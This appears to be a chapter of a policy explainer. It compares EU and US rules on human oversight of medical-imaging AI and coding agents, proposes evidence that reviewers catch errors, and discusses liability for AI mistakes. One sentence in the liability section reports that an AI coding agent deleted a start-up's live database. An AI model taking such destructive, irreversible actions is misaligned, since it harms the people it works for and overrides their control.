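In the EU and the US, software that analyses medical images usually needs an outside review before a company can sell it, but anyone can use a coding agent without permission. The imaging rules require detailed evidence about the software, but much less about whether the people who supervise it catch its mistakes.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places special duties on "high-risk" AI systems, and its Article 14 covers human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. A provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer, which is the organisation that uses it. The people who do the overseeing must be able to do five things:

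| What the overseer must be able to do | Example in breast screening |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for faults | Know that a new mammography machine can raise the false alarm rate |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Remember that a "normal" tag may be wrong |
| Interpret the output correctly | Know what a risk score of 10 means |
| Decide not to use the system, or override its output | Recall a woman whose scan the AI rated low-risk |
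| Interrupt the system so that it stops safely | Send every scan back to radiologists |

Providers have to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. Article 14 therefore doesn't require a person to approve every output. Vara's autonomous triage could plausibly comply if radiologists can monitor the software and go back to reading every scan, although they can't override its result for a scan they never see.

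The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. This resembles double reading, but Article 14 does not require a second person to check medical images.

The clause on automation bias is weak because it concerns awareness of the bias, and a warning didn't stop clinicians from following wrong advice on chest X-rays. A provider could probably satisfy the clause with a section in the manual and some training. Another article of the Act requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

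### The new dates, and where medical devices stand

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies need were late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, including most diagnostic software.

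A system already on sale by then is exempt until its design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same type and model, so a hospital could buy software in 2029 that has never had to meet Article 14. But imaging software changes often, and a major update could end the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some used in public screening programmes, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

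The amendment also narrowed the definition of a "safety component". According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance won't automatically count as high-risk. This might exempt a feature that schedules scans more efficiently, but it is unlikely to help makers of diagnostic software, because that software is itself a medical device, not a component of one.

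Device makers wanted a much broader exemption. *AI Act deal lands* (2026), from their trade association, MedTech Europe, argues that device law is already rigorous and that a second set of rules adds cost and could delay patients' access to new technology. The machinery industry won such an exemption, but medical devices remain under both laws.

That could still change in two ways. By 2 August 2027, the European Commission must specify where it will limit the AI Act's duties because a product law already gives equal or better protection. Article 14 is among the articles it can limit. The Commission's *Proposal for a regulation to simplify rules* (2025) would also revise device law and the AI Act's list of covered products. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission could still write AI rules for devices under this proposal, taking the human oversight requirement into account.

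The Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December 2026 to keep most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from testing, but it is still fair to ask what would replace Article 14. The full Parliament and the member states have yet to agree on a final text.

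### What EU device law already demands

The Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, sorts products by risk. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa, and higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm. Vara's and ChestLink's autonomous products are in Class IIb. Before a product in any of these classes goes on sale, an independent organisation called a notified body must assess the manufacturer's quality system and technical documents.

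The manufacturer must show that the product works as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. It must keep collecting evidence after the sale and report serious incidents. But the regulation requires a public summary of the clinical evidence only for implants and Class III devices, so Vara doesn't have to publish how many cancers its software cleared as normal.

Manufacturers must also reduce the risk of use errors as far as possible, taking into account users' training and working conditions. They usually do this through usability tests, in which typical users try to complete tasks with the product. Such a test can show that radiologists find the product's override button and understand its score, but not that they would notice when a clearly displayed score is wrong.

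### The US route

Most AI medical devices in the US reach the market through a review called 510(k). The manufacturer must show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale in its intended use, technology and performance. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through De Novo review instead, as IDx-DR did in 2018. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

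The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices by June 2026, mostly for radiology, cardiology and neurology. None appeared to use generative AI, so the newest systems that draft whole radiology reports still lacked authorisation.

Any significant change to an authorised device normally needs a new submission. This is awkward for AI makers, who may want to retrain their systems every few months. Since 2022 the law has let them submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how they will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, they can make those changes without another review. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI devices in August 2025. Such a plan would have been useful in London, for example, to set out how to recalibrate a mammography system's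 threshold for new scanners.

Some software that advises doctors doesn't count as a device at all. Carey, in *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance*, lists four conditions that such software must meet, which the FDA clarified in January 2026:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or certain other medical signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
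- It lets the professional review the basis for its advice independently, so that they needn't rely mainly on the advice.

The first condition keeps all image analysis under FDA review. The American College of Radiology (ACR) adds that the FDA generally also regulates online services that interpret images directly for consumers. But software that works only from a radiologist's written findings may no longer need review, even if it recommends a specific diagnosis. Bill Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute told Carey that this makes many uses of language models possible, and that one risk is a wrong recommendation that the professional doesn't catch.

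The fourth condition depends on the software's intended purpose. The developer must make independent review possible, but doesn't have to show that busy doctors carry it out. This is a weak basis for an exemption, given how often professionals in experiments accepted wrong answers.

The FDA was more sceptical about human checking when it considered a petition from Harrison.ai, which sells imaging AI. The company wanted four types of radiology software to skip 510(k) review under certain conditions, including monitoring after the sale. Carey explains the agency's refusal on 1 April 2026 in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. Harrison.ai had argued that radiologists readily detect changes that make the software less safe or effective. The FDA replied that the true diagnosis often isn't known until after a wrong output has done harm. In breast screening, a doctor needs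 a biopsy to tell for certain whether the software's alert is a false alarm.

The agency also rejected the idea that a company with one authorised product can be trusted to develop the next without review. For one type of software, it had put every application it eventually cleared on hold, in each case partly because of problems with performance tests or their results. Many of the applicants already had an authorised product.

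### Evidence about the people who use the software

US regulations require makers of detection and diagnosis aids to test whether people reading medical images do better with the software. Makers of triage software must test whether it gets urgent images read sooner. For IDx-DR's category, makers must test whether training prepares staff to use the software, which means taking good photographs, since staff don't check the diagnosis.

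These tests are useful, but a reader can improve on average and still accept most of the AI's errors. The main gap in the rules is the last row of this table:

| Question | EU device law | AI Act, Article 14 | US device rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the intended users operate and understand it? | Evidence required | The design must allow it | Evidence required for some devices |
| Do readers do better with it? | Evidence required if the maker claims it | Not specified | Evidence required for detection and diagnosis aids |
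| What share of its errors do users catch? | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |

If a maker's safety case depends on readers catching wrong outputs, the FDA or a notified body might ask to see how readers respond to them. But neither US nor EU law routinely requires this.

Evidence collected after a device is sold has a similar gap. Manufacturers must report serious incidents, but a hospital can report a missed cancer as an incident only if someone connects it to the software. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has told the FDA to assess whether it needs new powers to monitor how AI devices perform in use. The FDA has also asked the public for ideas on how to measure that performance.

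### Why coding is different

Programmers don't need a licence in most countries, and no general law requires a person to review code before a company releases it. Writing software is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 doesn't normally apply to coding agents. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties are due to start in December 2027, will require makers of digital products to test and review the products' security regularly, but it doesn't require a person to read each code change.

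The rules are much stricter when a failure could injure someone, and they apply whether a person or an AI wrote the code:

- **Medical devices.** Makers usually follow the standard IEC 62304. It requires documented planning, testing and control of changes, with more checks for software that could cause serious injury.
- **Aircraft.** US and European authorities accept the standard DO-178C as a way to show that software is safe. For software whose failure could be catastrophic, it sets 71 objectives, and 30 of them require an independent check of the developer's work.
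- **Cars.** Many manufacturers follow the safety standard ISO 26262. The EU approves new types of car before sale and has rules on cybersecurity and software updates. In the US, manufacturers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards.

DO-178C also requires developers to qualify any tool that replaces a required step, unless people verify the tool's output. Qualifying a tool means providing evidence that it can be trusted with that step. A developer who wants to stop checking an agent's code would therefore have to provide this evidence about the agent first. That would be difficult with present methods, because an agent can give different results for the same request.

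The AI Act's 2026 amendment requires the Commission to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules for AI that serves as a safety component in aircraft. An ordinary program is not an AI system merely because an AI agent wrote it, so the amendment does not address the use of AI to write ordinary aircraft software.

For other software, contracts set many of the requirements. A bank can require its supplier to have a named person approve every change to the bank's payment system. The supplier can cap the compensation it would owe if something went wrong. Small customers usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms.

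The EU's new Product Liability Directive gives people some protection that doesn't depend on a contract. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software and AI systems, apart from free and open-source software supplied non-commercially. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can presume a defect if the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a system that people can't properly oversee might meet the second condition.

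However, the directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that isn't used for work. Only individuals can claim under it. A start-up like PocketOS, whose agent deleted its live database, would have to rely on its contracts or on other national law.

### The case against oversight mandates

The best-known critique of such laws is a 2022 paper by Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* examines 41 policies, most of which assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes. Green argues that the evidence shows they mostly can't. People defer to bad advice, override good advice, and often make worse decisions with the algorithm than it would make alone.

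Green also argues that these policies make flawed systems look acceptable. Suppose a welfare agency wants to use a fraud detection program that often accuses innocent people. Critics would normally demand that the agency fix the program or drop it. If an official must approve each accusation, the agency can answer that a human makes the final decision, and the vendor can say that its program only gives advice. The agency then uses the program although nobody has shown that the officials catch its mistakes.

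The evidence from imaging and coding supports much of the first argument, although PRAIM's radiologists did not simply accept the software's alerts. The argument about legitimacy is harder to test, because nobody knows which systems organisations would have abandoned if they couldn't point to a human reviewer. The FDA's exemption for advice that a doctor can review is a plausible example of the problem. But in its answer to Harrison.ai, the FDA refused to accept human checking as a substitute for evidence.

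Defenders of Article 14 can reply that the AI Act also requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, and requires their providers to manage risks. Article 14 is aimed particularly at the risks that remain after these steps. Besides checking individual answers, overseers can shut down a system that has started to malfunction, consider a patient's objection, or use information that the system never received.

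This is a good argument for monitoring and for the power to stop a system, but it does little to justify a rule that relies on one tired person to catch rare errors among thousands of correct results.

### A rule that requires evidence

Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they should have to justify using one at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review. A similar rule for hospitals and software companies could start with the number they assume in their safety cases.

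Suppose an AI system makes 10 serious errors per 1,000 cases, and its maker assumes that reviewers will catch 80% of them, leaving two. The maker then plants known errors in a realistic workload and finds that reviewers catch only 40%, which would leave six. Under the rule, the maker would have to improve the software, change the method of review, or show that six errors per 1,000 cases are acceptable.

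The test would need enough planted errors to estimate the reviewers' detection rate precisely. If reviewers caught 18 out of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. If they caught 90 out of 100, the range would be 83% to 94%. The test should also count the correct answers that reviewers changed to wrong ones, and compare the reviewers' results with those of the AI working alone. It would need to be repeated after a major change to the software or the workload.

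Such a rule might sometimes lead to less human review. If reviewers added nothing to the AI's accuracy, a hospital could have them monitor the system or examine patients instead of checking every case. A mandate that only requires a human reviewer applies whether or not the review is useful.

There are good objections to the idea. Testing is expensive, and small companies would find it hardest to afford. Reviewers may be more careful when they know they are being tested, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Results from one hospital may not apply to another with fewer staff. A workable version might require makers to run a large test before selling a system and hospitals to run small ones regularly, with the strictest requirements for systems whose errors are hardest to undo.

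### Who is liable when the AI is wrong?

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human, even one who had little control. The human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had less than five minutes to understand an emergency for which automation had left them poorly prepared, yet much of the public discussion focused on their errors.

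Radiologists could easily end up in a similar position. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, it will matter how closely the overseer followed the provider's instructions. A provider that tells radiologists to examine every result carefully partly protects itself, even if their workload makes that impossible.

Elish describes how people assign blame, but a court may reach a different result. A professional who could never be liable would also have less reason to be careful. It is better to match liability to control, so that a hospital is responsible for an impossible workload and a manufacturer for a defective product.

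In the US, a doctor is generally liable for an injury only if the care fell below what a reasonable doctor would have provided. Price, Gerke and Cohen applied this standard to AI in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Their analysis leads to the following results when a patient is harmed:

| What the AI recommended | What the doctor did | Is the doctor likely to be liable? |
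|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Followed it | No |
| Standard care | Overrode it | Yes |
| Unusual care | Followed it | Yes |
| Unusual care | Overrode it | No |

A doctor's liability depends on whether the treatment was standard, not on whether the doctor followed the AI's recommendation. This gives doctors a reason to ignore the AI whenever it recommends something unusual, which is also when it could help most. This may change as AI becomes part of normal practice, because a reasonable doctor might then be expected to use it.

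Overriding a correct AI may already count against a radiologist in court. In a 2025 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, mock jurors were more likely to side against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality if the AI had found it. Telling jurors how often the AI raised false alarms reduced this effect. Radiologists who fear such a verdict may recall more healthy women to be safe.

Hospitals usually have to pay for their employees' negligence, and they can also be liable for their own failures, such as poor training. When software is faulty, customers normally sue the company that released it, whether an employee or an AI agent wrote the code. The agent can't be liable because it isn't a legal person.

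For patients in the EU, the new directive partly addresses Elish's concern. If a defective product and a doctor's mistake together cause an injury, the maker can't reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the doctor. It can only try to recover some of the money from the doctor or hospital afterwards. Whether the doctor is liable still depends on national law, because the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

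A missed cancer doesn't prove that the software was defective. A system that detects 80% of cancers, as its maker promised, still misses one in five. If the radiologist was also reasonably careful, the patient may have no claim against anyone. Some countries compensate injured patients without requiring proof of fault, which would help these patients.

When AI reports scans without a radiologist, there is no obvious person to blame for a mistake. Since 2019 the American Medical Association's policy has been that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its failures and carry insurance against them. A screening programme could write these terms into its contract before it lets software clear scans alone, and a maker that refused them would be asking the programme to rely on the software more than the maker did.
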